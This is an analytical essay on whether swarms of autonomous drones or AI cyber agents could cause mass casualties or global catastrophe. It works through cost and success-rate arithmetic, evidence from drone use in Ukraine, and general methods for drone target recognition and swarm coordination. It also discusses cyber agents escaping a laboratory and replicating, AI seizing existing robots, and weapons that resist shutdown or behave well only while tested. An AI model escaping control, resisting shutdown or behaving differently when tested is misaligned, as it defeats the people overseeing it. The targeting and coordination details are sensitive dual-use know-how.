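# Destructive swarms of AI agents and robots as a route to catastrophe

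## What the scenario is and where it comes from

A destructive swarm is a very large number of autonomous machines that kill people, or wreck what people need to stay alive, on a catastrophic scale. The machines may be physical robots, such as drones, or AI programs that run only on computers. Since about 2015, computer scientists, arms-control campaigners and military analysts have argued over whether such a swarm could do as much harm as one nuclear bomb, do as much as a world war, or cause human extinction.

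In the physical form, aircraft release several hundred thousand small drones over a large city. No pilot steers them. Each drone has a camera, a small computer and a weapon that can kill one person, and it looks for people who match a description its operators wrote beforehand. The description may be a uniform, a list of faces, or any human being. The drones exchange data on the streets they have covered, so two seldom pursue the same person. Soldiers and police bring down many drones but run out of ammunition before they can stop the rest. Over the following days, the same thing happens in other cities.

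Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, describe the software form of the scenario. A state builds an AI program that can plan and carry out cyberattacks by itself, then loses control of it, either because an operation goes wrong or because the program escapes from the laboratory before it is deployed. Copies spread to computers in many countries and lie dormant most of the time, but some occasionally become active and attack power, water and fuel systems. When engineers clear one network, copies elsewhere reinfect it. Dubber and Lazar think complete removal could require re-engineering large parts of the world's telecommunications. Deaths would occur indirectly, through the loss of services such as heating, hospitals and clean water.

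### Terms

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a browser or a command line. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) distinguishes agents from ordinary tools such as hammers and toasters because an agent acts on its own to pursue an open-ended goal. A robot is a machine that senses and acts physically, such as a drone, a ground vehicle or a humanoid machine.

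An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, define it in nearly the same way, as did the researchers who signed the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015). The signatories excluded cruise missiles and drones whose human pilots choose every target. "Autonomous" means less here than it does in philosophy. Weber (2023), in *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence*, compares this autonomy to the target-seeking mechanism of a torpedo, since people write the criteria and the machine applies them. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a book chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, trace such weapons back to the homing torpedoes of the Second World War, and cite a 2017 survey that counted 49 deployed systems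 able to engage targets without an operator.

A swarm is a group of many agents or robots that share information and divide a task among themselves. A software swarm consists of AI agents alone. Many machines acting at the same time can look like a swarm from outside, but they are not one unless they coordinate in this way. The 103 Perdix drones that the US military launched from aircraft in an experiment made decisions collectively, changed formation and closed gaps when a drone dropped out. Alexey Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, also calls the 31 homemade drones that attacked a Russian base in Syria around the start of 2018 a swarm, but he reports no exchange of information among them, and without it they would not fit this definition. Many copies of a program can also act at once without being a swarm. The worms WannaCry and NotPetya, malicious programs that spread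 from computer to computer in 2017, had no logic for adapting to what they encountered, yet they did more than $14 billion of damage by Dubber and Lazar's count.

Coordination matters for two practical reasons. A force that needs one pilot per drone can grow only as fast as its supply of pilots, and machines that share no information waste effort on the same targets. But mass killing may not require a swarm. Turchin prints a five-line mock program (start, find a human, kill the human, repeat, end) to show that, once a sufficiently large robot army exists, turning it on everyone would take very little intelligence. Coordination would therefore reduce the number of machines needed for indiscriminate killing, but a large enough force might manage without it.

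### Scales of harm

A mass-casualty attack kills between hundreds and several hundred thousand people, usually in one city or country. Most published swarm scenarios are attacks of this kind. Maas and colleagues describe a debate about whether small states could use swarms to kill as many as 100,000 people, somewhat fewer than the 140,000 or more who died at Hiroshima.

Maas and colleagues count an event as a global catastrophe only if it kills at least one million people, across several regions of the world, within minutes to several years. They chose one million from within a range left open by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who held that 10,000 deaths might not qualify but ten million deaths, or ten trillion dollars of economic loss, would. A war in which drones killed three million people on two continents would meet the one-million threshold but fall short of ten million. An attack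 that killed two million people in a single country would not meet Maas and colleagues' criteria, because the deaths would all be in one region.

Collapse means that the institutions, industries and supplies that keep most people alive stop working, but some people survive. Extinction means that everyone dies. Turchin clearly distinguishes the two. A swarm that cut the world's population to a tenth would leave hundreds of millions alive, and he thinks humanity could survive it. The common phrase "existential risk" makes this distinction less clear. Hendrycks and colleagues apply it to any catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, including a permanent dystopia.

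These scales are so far apart that killing everyone would mean about 80,000 times as many deaths as an attack that killed 100,000 people. Yet people on both sides often argue as if the two were one question. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn classes armed, fully autonomous drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction, and Whittlestone and Clarke find his case strong. Turchin reports that some people in AI safety think autonomous weapons cannot become an existential risk and therefore distract from the danger of superintelligent AI. Both claims can be true, because Kallenborn expects swarms to match the bombs of Hiroshima and Nagasaki but fall short of most other major nuclear weapons. People who take "mass destruction" to mean the end of humanity will dismiss his argument because they have misunderstood it.

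According to Maas and colleagues, diplomats at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which began in 2014, discussed legal and moral properties, such as compliance with the laws of war, but hardly discussed how many people the weapons could kill. In the debate about software, the threshold for catastrophe is lower still. Dubber and Lazar take their definition from the jurist Richard Posner, who put the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami at the bottom of his scale. The tsunami killed far fewer than a million people, so their argument may succeed without establishing a risk of global catastrophe as Maas and colleagues define it.

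### Who directs the machines

Four kinds of director are possible: a state, a small group, nobody, and an AI system.

A state, with its money and factories, might build a swarm for a war between great powers or turn one on its own population. Maas and colleagues single out internal repression and genocide as cases that need more research. But a state also has rivals who can retaliate, and it often already has other means of mass killing. A small group, such as a terrorist organisation, could buy drones on a black market or hijack a fleet through a cyberattack, but Maas and colleagues doubt that it could reach a global scale or prepare such a large attack unnoticed.

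A catastrophe could also start by accident, without anyone intending it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "flash war", in which one automated defence system reacts to an attack that never happened, an opponent's system responds, and the exchange escalates faster than the people in charge can intervene. They compare this to the stock-market crash of 2010, when trading algorithms amplified one another and wiped out a trillion dollars of share value in minutes. Such an accident could only happen if states had already built large automated forces, so competition between states matters even if none of them intends a massacre.

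The last case is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can stop them in time. Turchin suggests that an AI too limited to invent its own weapons would take over the robots that armies already had. Many people think of this case first because of the Terminator films and their fictional AI, Skynet. In 2018, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and three co-authors complained that defence officials had dismissed concerns about autonomous weapons because their experts did not expect "the Skynet thing". Humans could use such weapons for mass killing without any loss of control. Weber agrees and adds that the films exaggerate the technology so much that they distract from what it can already do.

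### How the idea developed

Turchin traces the idea back to Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible* (1964), in which a spaceship's crew meets clouds of tiny machines, each almost mindless, that are overwhelming together. In the 1980s, writers on nanotechnology developed the idea in technical terms. Eric Drexler warned in *Engines of Creation* (1986) about molecular machines that copy themselves and spread out of control. Robert Freitas later wrote that a single suitcase could hold fifty billion microscopic weapons, enough to kill humanity. Turchin repeats this figure and gives each weapon a weight of 200 micrograms, but fifty billion of them would then weigh ten tonnes, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong.

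The 2015 open letter was about autonomous weapons that its signatories thought feasible "within years, not decades". Russell and his fellow computer scientist Toby Walsh announced it at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, and Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 others among the first signatories. They mainly argued that because autonomous weapons need no rare or costly raw materials, every significant military power could mass-produce them, and they would then reach the black market. The signatories called them "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". About a week later, Scientific American used a stronger label in the headline *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*.

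Most people learned of the idea from "Slaughterbots", a film of under ten minutes that Russell made with a professional crew and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme technological risks. Cussins (2017) reported in *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* that Russell presented it in November 2017 at an event during the UN weapons talks in Geneva. The film opens with a company's chief executive on stage, presenting palm-sized drones that recognise faces and kill with a small explosive charge. He tells the audience that a $25 million order buys enough drones to kill half a city, "the bad half". Unknown attackers then use such drones against members of parliament and against students, whom the drones pick out by their social media profiles. Russell appears at the end and warns that the film only combines existing technologies. It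 drew two million views within days. When the Future of Life Institute announced a sequel in *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021), it claimed over 70 million views for the original.

Paul Scharre, of the think tank Center for a New American Security, answered within weeks. In an article excerpted by CNAS (2017), he called the film "very much science fiction", although he accepted that the technology existed. He objected to four assumptions, which Mind Matters (2018) quotes: that governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments cannot keep military weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can mount large coordinated attacks. Russell and his co-authors replied that states might well have reasons to build drone armies, that defence against small drones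 is hard, and that terrorists could get hold of many of them. In a second article, excerpted by CNAS (2018), Scharre wrote that the two sides agreed on what engineers could build but disagreed about how politics and institutions would respond. In 2021 the institute answered its critics by pointing to battlefield use, but this is weak support. A UN report described autonomous drones in Libya in 2020, but Weber notes that nobody confirmed it, and a few such drones in a war are poor evidence about attacks with hundreds of thousands.

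In 2018, Turchin wrote one of the first assessments of the risk swarms pose to humanity as a whole. He turned each of the usual objections into a condition, arguing that swarms become a global danger only if advanced general AI arrives late compared with drone technology, drones become extremely cheap (below a dollar each, on his cost model), defences lag, and the world's armed forces come to treat swarms as a strategic weapon against civilians. He thought swarms alone were unlikely to cause extinction, but found it much more plausible that they would contribute to collapse in a world war. Maas and colleagues, who wrote after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, thought even one million deaths from swarms were out of reach in the near term, mainly because production was limited and states had cheaper ways to kill on that scale. However, their production figures date from 2019 and 2020,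 and drone manufacture is the part of their argument most likely to be out of date.

Concern about software agents developed separately. Military researchers had for some time expected programs to fight one another. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (2018) is a design for defensive NATO agents that would patrol networks, hide from enemy agents and destroy them. *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race* (2025) raises a newer worry, that AI agents could give the skills cyber warfare depends on to people who never had them. Dubber and Lazar then explicitly compared software agents with robots. They argue that a rogue armed robot resembles an industrial accident and runs out of fuel and ammunition, while a program needs neither and can copy itself. They acknowledged that nobody had publicly shown a fully autonomous cyber weapon in use. In July 2026,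 hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, the evaluation organisation METR reported the following month. This was a real case of the software form, though the harm was far below every scale described above.

### What the scenario would need

The objections of Scharre and Turchin, together with Dubber and Lazar's point about fuel and ammunition, imply that a swarm must meet a series of requirements to cause a catastrophe. A swarm that fails to meet one of them may still attack, but the harm will be smaller in scale.

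1. Somebody must have enough machines, and if each kills at most one person, that number is the number of intended victims divided by the success rate, the share of machines launched that reach a target and have the intended effect.
2. The machines must find people or vital systems, and share them out, without a human pilot for each machine.
3. Factories must build the robots and crews must keep them powered and repaired for as long as the attack lasts, unless the robots can do this work or build more robots themselves.
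4. Enough machines must get past defences, including those that people improvise after the first attack.
5. One actor, or one error, must be able to set the whole force in motion before anyone with the power to stop it does so.
6. In the software form, agents must copy themselves to new computers faster than defenders remove them, and must turn their access into physical harm.
7. For collapse or extinction, the harm must outlast the attack itself or reach the people whom the first waves missed, down to those on remote islands and in submarines.

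## How many machines mass killing would take

The number of machines an attacker needs follows from a short calculation:

machines needed = deaths ÷ (success rate × deaths per successful machine)

"Deaths" is the number of people the attacker means to kill. The success rate is the share of all launched machines that succeed, so drones that break down, get lost or hit a wall count as failures, as do those that soldiers shoot down. Deaths per successful machine is one for a small drone that destroys itself in killing one person, and more for a drone with a large bomb. If one drone in four succeeds and each successful drone kills one person, an attacker needs 4,000 drones to kill 1,000 people.

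The cost follows from the number:

cost = machines needed × unit price × delivery markup

The unit price is what it costs to build or buy one machine. The delivery markup multiplies that price to cover whatever brings the machines within range of their targets, such as ships or aircraft. A markup of two means that delivery costs as much as the machines.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, made the best-known estimate of how many drones a mass killing would take. According to Maas and colleagues, he assumed that small lethal drones could cost as little as $100 each, that half would succeed in killing one person, and that delivery would double the cost. Killing 100,000 people would then take 200,000 drones and $40 million, or $400 per death. The total is somewhat less than the price of one American land-based nuclear missile with its warheads. The fictional salesman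 in "Slaughterbots" says a $25 million order is enough to kill half a city, which would be $50 per death if half a city means 500,000 people.

The table scales Aguirre's example up to one million deaths, the lowest number Maas and colleagues count as a global catastrophe, and varies the price and success rate. Every row assumes one death per successful machine and a delivery markup of two.

| Deaths | Unit price | Success rate | Machines needed | Cost |
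|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $100 | 50% | 200,000 | $40 million |
| 1 million | $100 | 50% | 2 million | $400 million |
| 1 million | $500 | 50% | 2 million | $2 billion |
| 1 million | $100 | 5% | 20 million | $4 billion |
| 1 million | $500 | 5% | 20 million | $20 billion |

For the same million deaths, the most expensive case costs fifty times as much as the cheapest. The higher price per machine accounts for a factor of five and the lower success rate for a factor of ten. The success rate also matters more in practice. A rich state could pay $20 billion, but a lower success rate also means building, storing, moving and launching ten times as many machines. The success rate is also the least certain number, because drone prices are easy to look up but nobody has measured how often drones would succeed in an attack of this kind.

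The success rate is also unlikely to stay the same as the swarm grows. A larger swarm may overwhelm defences that would stop a smaller one. Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, cites a model in which eight drones attack an American destroyer and four hit it, which matches Aguirre's 50%, although jamming would reduce the number of hits. In an attack on a crowd, though, people run indoors once the first drones have struck, leaving fewer in the open for later drones to hit. Two million drones over one city would therefore probably kill fewer than ten times as many people as 200,000 would. To get a tenfold increase, an attacker would have to strike about ten cities at nearly the same moment, before people in any of them had been warned.

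An attacker could also try to kill more people with each machine. Maas and colleagues accept that one drone might kill dozens or even thousands, depending on its weapon and where it strikes, but they point out that the supply of weapons rather than drones would then limit the attack. Turchin thinks a drone that could kill between ten and a hundred unprotected people would be larger, more expensive and easier to hit. If each drone killed ten times as many people but cost ten times as much, the attacker would need fewer drones but save no money, and the attack would cost more if defenders shot down a larger share of them.

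Aguirre's markup for delivery is a guess, and it may well be too low. Turchin estimated in 2018 that a small battery-powered drone could fly for about ten minutes and cover one or two kilometres, and that the vehicles needed to carry a swarm to its targets would therefore cost more than the swarm. At his figure of 100 grams per drone, the 20 million drones in the table would weigh 2,000 tonnes without packaging or launch equipment. An army already camped outside a city would pay much less for delivery than one attacking across an ocean.

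### What it would cost to kill everyone

Turchin applied the same reasoning to the whole human population. He rounded it up to ten billion people, took $30 as the price of a cheap camera drone, and assumed every drone would reach and kill one person. The total was $300 billion. With the actual population of a little over eight billion, it would be about $250 billion. Even without counting defences or delivery, he thought the sum was too large for terrorists or superpowers.

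He then asked what price would make such a swarm affordable. The largest military projects, such as a new series of American nuclear submarines, cost more than $100 billion over several years, and he took that figure as the most a superpower would pay. It would buy ten billion perfect drones at $10 each, so he set $10 as the highest price at which drones could become a global risk. He added that the price might have to fall below $1.

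The lower figure is more realistic, because $10 leaves no money for failures or transport. If delivery doubles the cost, as in Aguirre's example, the drones can cost at most $5 each, and at that price every drone must kill somebody. At $1 each, one in five must succeed. With Turchin's original $30 drone and Aguirre's 50% success rate, killing ten billion people would cost $1.2 trillion, including delivery. With a 5% success rate, it would cost $12 trillion. Turchin expected mass production to lower the price to about $1.30, but the attack would still exceed his budget unless about a quarter of the drones succeeded.

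Turchin supposes that a few million hard-to-reach people, in bunkers, on warships and at defended bases, would take hundreds of drones each, or about a billion drones in all. This adds only a tenth to his total because he thinks billions of others, who cannot stay in their basements for more than a few days, would have no real protection. But if half of humanity found shelter good enough that killing each person took ten drones, the attacker would need 55 billion drones instead of ten billion.

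### Whether a swarm is a weapon of mass destruction

Kallenborn's 2020 study for a US Air Force research centre uses the first of the two formulas. In principle, an attacker who wants more deaths can launch more drones. Kallenborn concludes that a swarm can pass any threshold for mass harm, and gives the example of 10,000 drones armed with large bombs and missiles. He uses the label "weapon of mass destruction" only for armed swarms that move and choose targets without human control.

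Kallenborn's argument depends on autonomy, because he thinks it would be infeasible to find an operator for each attack drone in a swarm of tens or hundreds of thousands. He expects states that want very large swarms to be tempted to let the drones choose their own targets.

To decide whether drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction, Kallenborn asks why people separate nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from others. He finds three reasons: they can do far more harm, they are morally different because their users cannot keep the harm away from civilians, and they injure people in unusual ways, through radiation, poison or disease. He thinks fully autonomous swarms meet the first two criteria, the second since a drone that must tell a rifle from a rake in poor light will kill civilians even when its operators do not want it to. They do not meet the third, because a drone's bullets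 and explosives work like any others.

This last difference affects the numbers more than Kallenborn allows. An infectious disease can spread from its first victims to others, and fallout can injure people long after a nuclear explosion. A drone with an ordinary weapon kills the people it reaches, so the attacker needs enough drones to reach nearly every victim. Hunger and untreated injuries could add deaths if the attack kept a city under siege, but Aguirre and Turchin count only the people drones kill directly.

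Kallenborn sets a much lower limit on the harm than his remark about thresholds suggests. He wrote in 2020 that swarms are less lethal than traditional weapons of mass destruction. In his comparison with the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs a year later, he put the toll at tens of thousands of deaths. START's announcement of his talk, *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, compares swarms with chemical weapons, biological weapons that do not spread from person to person, and perhaps small nuclear weapons.

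These statements are compatible only if "any threshold" refers to what is arithmetically possible and "tens of thousands" refers to what somebody might build. The example of 10,000 drones shows how far apart the two are. For them to kill a million people, each successful drone would have to kill 200 people at a 50% success rate, or 2,000 at 5%.

In an article for the Modern War Institute, Kallenborn supported his claim about scale with displays by Intel, which flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. "Give all 2,018 drones bombs", he wrote, and they could certainly cause mass casualties. That is probably true, but 2,018 is about a hundredth of the number in Aguirre's smallest example, and flying in formation is far easier than finding people who are trying to hide. Kallenborn also calls the amount of harm "highly context dependent", because defences could greatly reduce it.

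Some critics dispute that swarms are weapons of mass destruction. Nayan, writing in the Journal of Defence Studies, reports that some scholars think armed forces could match small nuclear weapons with swarms, while others reply that a drone in itself may act like a conventional weapon. The reply has merit for a single drone, but Kallenborn is classifying the whole swarm. An artillery shell is also a conventional weapon, and armies have destroyed cities with enough of them. It is harder for Kallenborn to explain why a large swarm should count as a weapon of mass destruction when a large artillery force does not. His best answer is that the artillery needs thousands of soldiers who might refuse or fail to carry out a massacre, while the swarm may need very few.

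Other critics would abandon the term "weapon of mass destruction" altogether. The researcher Seth Carus found 20 definitions in use within the US government alone. Some cover only nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, while others include anything that causes enough destruction. Critics also fear that politicians can use the term to win support for wars by making chemical weapons sound as destructive as nuclear ones. *In Defense of 'WMD'* (Kallenborn, 2020) opens by quoting George W. Bush on the eve of the invasion of Iraq, the case that did most to discredit the term.

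Kallenborn's reply relies on a 2012 Washington Post poll. Only 17% of Americans wanted their country to intervene militarily in Syria, but 63% would have supported intervention if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its people. Because the pollsters named chemical weapons specifically, Kallenborn concludes that people were not confusing them with nuclear weapons. The poll does show that chemical weapons alarm people under their own name, but not whether the broader term would alarm them even more.

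Treaties ban weapons of mass destruction from the seabed and outer space without defining them, so calling a swarm a weapon of mass destruction has practical consequences, but it does not change how many people the swarm can kill.

### What the war in Ukraine adds

When Kallenborn wrote his study, he had almost no evidence from real attacks. His closest example was the 2018 drone attack on Russian bases in Syria. He counts 13 drones in that attack, while Turchin counts 31. Russia said it had stopped them all without injuries. A rebel group said it had destroyed an expensive missile launcher, but Kallenborn could find no independent confirmation.

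The war in Ukraine has involved far more drones. *AI-controlled weapons are here and scary* (Dahm, 2026) repeats an estimate that Ukraine would have produced about five million drones by 2025. That is more than the two million machines needed for a million deaths at Aguirre's success rate, and a quarter of the 20 million needed at a 5% success rate. So industry can now make machines in the numbers shown in the table, although many of Ukraine's drones carry cameras or supplies instead of weapons, and soldiers use them up over months.

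Attacks that launch everything at once are far smaller. According to UN Ukraine (2025), several large Russian attacks in 2025 used more than 500 missiles and long-range drones within a short period, enough to saturate the airspace over major cities. Aguirre's attack on 100,000 people would need 400 times that many machines, though each would be much smaller. The time between launches matters because people who survive the first hours can look for shelter, and the city's defenders can learn from the early strikes.

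There is little evidence on how many drones reach their targets. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, writes that 75% of some types of drone never do, but he does not name the types or give a source. If he is right, fewer than a quarter of those drones succeed, since some that arrive hit nobody. That is less than half of Aguirre's rate. Dahm also reports that jamming often prevents drones from finding their targets.

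It is even harder to say how many people each drone kills or injures. Choussat attributes 80% of the war's casualties to drone strikes, and Dahm reports that drones have caused between 75% and 95% of the damage on the ground since 2024. These shares show how much the armies depend on drones, but not how many casualties each drone causes. Drones could cause 80% of casualties even if only one in fifty hit a soldier, as long as the armies launched enough of them.

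The United Nations has counted the civilians whom short-range drones, the type closest to those in swarm scenarios, have killed and injured:

| Period | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 to April 2025 | 395 | 2,635 |
| April 2025 alone | 42 | 283 |
| July 2026 alone | 111 | 710 |

UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025) gives the total to April 2025. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's short-range drone strikes cause over 3,000 civilian casualties in Ukraine* reports that April was the worst month up to then. The July figures, from Frontliner's *The drone sees its target*, set another record, and by then monthly deaths had grown more than two and a half times in 15 months.

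Other weapons still hurt more civilians than short-range drones do. Global Issues' *Civilians in Ukraine face death and injury amid new attacks* (2025) cites UN figures showing that these drones caused nearly 30% of all civilian casualties in September 2025. Based on the July 2026 figures, their share was about 27%. The share has hardly changed because the war as a whole has become more dangerous for civilians. UN News' *‘Hunted’ by drones* (2026) reports 293 civilian deaths from all weapons in June 2026, the most in any month since April 2022, and Frontliner reports 437 for July.

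The UN counts also suggest that many people survive a drone strike. About 13% of the casualties up to April 2025 died, and the proportion was nearly the same in July 2026. In Aguirre's example, a drone succeeds only if it kills someone. If a quarter of drones arrived, each of these hit one person, and 13% of the people hit died, about 3% of the drones launched would kill someone, and a million deaths would take some 31 million drones. At $500 each, with delivery doubling the cost, they would cost about $31 billion. This is slightly worse for the attacker than the last row of the first table, but it is a rough estimate, because the arrival rate is an unsourced assumption and a single drone may hit several people or none.

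Battlefield figures probably understate what drones could do to unprotected civilians. Both armies aim most of their drones at soldiers and vehicles, which partly explains the small number of civilian deaths. Soldiers have trenches, jammers and years of practice, while Kallenborn expects crowds of civilians to have little or no protection. Choussat adds that an attacker who does not care whom the drones kill can skip much of the careful identification that a battlefield requires. The civilians in the UN counts are also harder targets than people who have never seen a drone, because they expect one every time they leave the house. Many people have fled the areas near the front, and UN Ukraine reports that those who fled told its monitors they had felt hunted while shopping, cycling or walking their dogs.

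Other differences would make mass killing harder. Human pilots still steer most short-range drones in Ukraine, and they can follow a person behind a car or wait for someone to come out of a building. A swarm without pilots would have to do this itself. The crews also work within a short flight of their targets, so they avoid most of the cost of delivering drones to a distant city. In a city, most people are behind walls for much of the day. Kallenborn also notes that even modest winds interfere with the cameras of small drones.

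A surprise attack on an unprepared city could therefore begin with a success rate well above 3%, but that rate could fall quickly as people took shelter. Aguirre's 50% would have to be the average over the whole attack, including the drones that arrived after the streets had emptied. The Ukrainian figures don't support an average that high, but they don't rule it out either. The UN monitors count victims but not launches, so their figures don't show how many drones it took to kill those 111 people in July.

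## Finding targets and acting together without human pilots

A drone pilot in Ukraine does five jobs on an attack flight: finding the way, recognising a vehicle or person on the screen, deciding whether to attack, following the target if it moves, and steering the drone into it. A swarm without pilots has to do all five with software, and doing any of them badly lowers the success rate.

If the five jobs fail independently, a drone's overall success rate is the product of its success rates on each job. A drone that does each job correctly 90% of the time succeeds on 59% of its flights (0.9⁵). To reach Aguirre's 50%, it must do each job correctly about 87% of the time, even if nobody shoots back. At 50% on each job, only about 3% of drones succeed. This happens to match the rough estimate from Ukrainian casualty counts, although jamming partly explains the low Ukrainian figure.

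### What one machine has to do alone

Most drones find their position from satellite signals, and most pilots steer through a radio link or an optical cable. A drone without satellite signals or a link to a pilot can navigate by comparing the view from its camera with stored pictures of the ground. People choose the destination and load the pictures before launch, and the software matches landmarks along the way. Investigators found such pictures in Russian drones that came down in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, Kramer reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026). Matching is harder in fog, at night, over snow or open fields, and wherever shelling has changed the ground. Even with an exact position, a drone can fly into a building that its route did not allow for.

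To train software to recognise objects, people collect thousands of pictures and label what they show, such as a river, a truck or a person. A learning program then finds patterns that separate these classes. In flight, the software scores how well each object in view fits a class, and treats it as a target if the score is above a threshold set by engineers. Raising the threshold reduces attacks on objects that only look like people, such as scarecrows, but makes the drone miss more people who are half hidden. Rain, smoke, clutter and decoys make both errors more common.

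Testing catches fewer of these errors than one might expect. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, explain that developers usually split one collection of data at random into a part for training the software and a part for testing it. The test pictures therefore resemble the training pictures, and a high score is weak evidence of how well the software will work in a city or season that the collection lacks. Accuracy also falls during a war, as the surroundings change and armies adopt new uniforms. An attacker who wants to kill indiscriminately would not care about uniforms, but would still need software that recognises people under umbrellas, in cars and behind windows.

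Colijn and Podar also warn that an autonomous weapon might resist being switched off, or behave well only while its makers are testing it. Those warnings apply to a future weapon carrying a more general AI. The small programs in today's drones label shapes and correct flight paths, and they don't make plans that a shutdown could interrupt.

A human usually still chooses the target. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of a drone from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, which dozens of military units use. The pilot flies it towards the target, selects an object on the screen and lets go of the controls once the software has locked on. The software then flies the drone for the last 500 metres. The head of the test team said the software can recognise vehicles, light armour, tanks and flying objects, and did not mention people.

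Russia's cheap, mass-produced Molniya drone works in a similar way but is less able to recognize objects. According to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the standard software follows a moving patch that stands out from its background. It does not classify the object, so the operator has to decide whether it is worth attacking. Without an operator, a drone needs a rule written beforehand, such as attacking the nearest object that scores above the threshold. Such a rule takes no account of an ambulance parked beside a tank unless the people who wrote it planned for ambulances.

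Following a target is the most mature of these skills on small drones. The software predicts where the target will be in the next picture, searches that area, and repeats this many times a second. It can lose a person who steps behind a car, or switch to the wrong person when two people cross paths. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that Russia introduced machine vision on its Lancet attack drones in the second half of 2023, and Ukrainian forces demonstrated drones with the same ability in March 2024.

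By spring 2025, Ukrainian crews had flown one such model, the Bumblebee, on more than 1,000 combat missions, according to the maker's figures in Digi24's *„Viespile” și „Bondarii” ucigași care au speriat Kremlinul*, a Romanian account of New York Times reporting. On one mission, after jamming stopped two ordinary drones, a pilot chose a building where Russian drone operators were hiding, then pressed a button. He lost contact with the drone during its approach, but it still hit the building.

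Nobody could tell from the film of that attack whether it had hurt anyone inside. No drone that destroys itself can check the result, so a swarm needs other machines to observe it. Without them, the swarm will leave survivors and send more drones at people who are already dead. A pilot with a working link can also break off when a child walks into view, whereas software breaks off only under conditions that somebody wrote into it, and nobody can call the drone back once the link is gone.

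### How a swarm divides the work

Many drones can fly close together with very simple rules. In 1987 the computer-graphics researcher Craig Reynolds imitated a flock of birds by giving each simulated bird three: keep away from close neighbours, match their speed and direction, and stay near the middle of the group. In a drone, the three rules combine into one correction, which the software recalculates many times a second:

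change in velocity = a × (push away from close neighbours) + b × (neighbours' average velocity − own velocity) + c × (pull towards the neighbours' centre)

A larger *a* spreads the group out and a larger *c* draws it together. Each drone needs to observe only the few drones around it, so the method works as well for ten thousand as for ten, and the group closes the gap when one is lost. But the rules only hold the formation together and don't determine where any drone looks or what it does.

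The drones can share a map to search an area together. The software divides the area into squares and records when a drone last looked at each one and how likely it is to contain a target. When two drones exchange maps, each keeps the more recent entry for every square, so both avoid streets that either has covered. Entries go out of date as people move. If a drone receives the same sighting through two neighbours and counts it twice, it will also be too confident that someone is there.

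Tasks can then go to the lowest bidder, as in an auction. Suppose five drones have to photograph a bridge, a station and a harbour after a flood, and each place needs only one drone. Every drone bids the number of minutes it would need to reach each place.

| Drone | Bridge | Station | Harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| D | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| E | 9 | 7 | 5 |

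A makes the lowest bid, two minutes for the bridge, so it takes the bridge and drops out of the bidding. The lowest remaining bid is D's four minutes for the harbour, so D goes there. For the station, C bids six, E seven and B eight, so C goes. The three flights take 12 minutes in total, and B and E stay in reserve. If D crashes on the way, the harbour is auctioned again and E wins it with a bid of five.

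The result is good but not the best possible, since sending A to the station, B to the bridge and D to the harbour would take 11 minutes in total. The auction misses this because it gives A the bridge without first accounting for how much longer the others would take to reach the station. Checking every combination would find the best assignment, but the number of combinations grows so fast that large groups use a slightly worse one.

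Even the number of bids becomes too large as a swarm grows. Five drones bidding on three places produce 15 bids, while 200,000 drones bidding on 100,000 targets would produce 20 billion. A very large swarm would therefore have to split into neighbourhoods that hold their own auctions, and two drones might still go after the same target where neighbourhoods meet.

If jamming stops all messages in the flood example, each drone can only compare its own times. A, B and C all fly to the bridge, D and E both fly to the harbour, and none photographs the station. If the jamming only separates A and B from the others, each group holds its own auction. In the first group, A takes the bridge and B takes the harbour. In the second, C takes the bridge, D takes the harbour and E takes the station. All three places are covered, but no drone is left in reserve.

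An attacker could make communication between drones unnecessary by giving each one its own block of streets before launch, although a drone that crashes would leave its block unsearched. For indiscriminate killing, losing all coordination might matter less than the flood example suggests. If 1,000 drones each pick one of 1,000 people at random, about 63% of the people will be picked at least once, because the chance that every drone picks someone else is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Real drones would do worse, since they would crowd around whoever was easiest to see. Still, the loss of communication alone would not save most of the people outdoors. Poor target recognition could reduce the death toll far more.

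Drones can also coordinate a little without radio. CSIS reports that Russia's V2U attack drones fly in staggered formations of six or seven with markings painted on their wings. It infers, but cannot confirm, that the drones' cameras use these markings to tell the drones apart. Sight would be enough for spacing and heading, which depend only on where the neighbours are and how they move. It would be a poor way to exchange maps or bids, and it fails when a building or cloud blocks the view.

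### One fault in every machine

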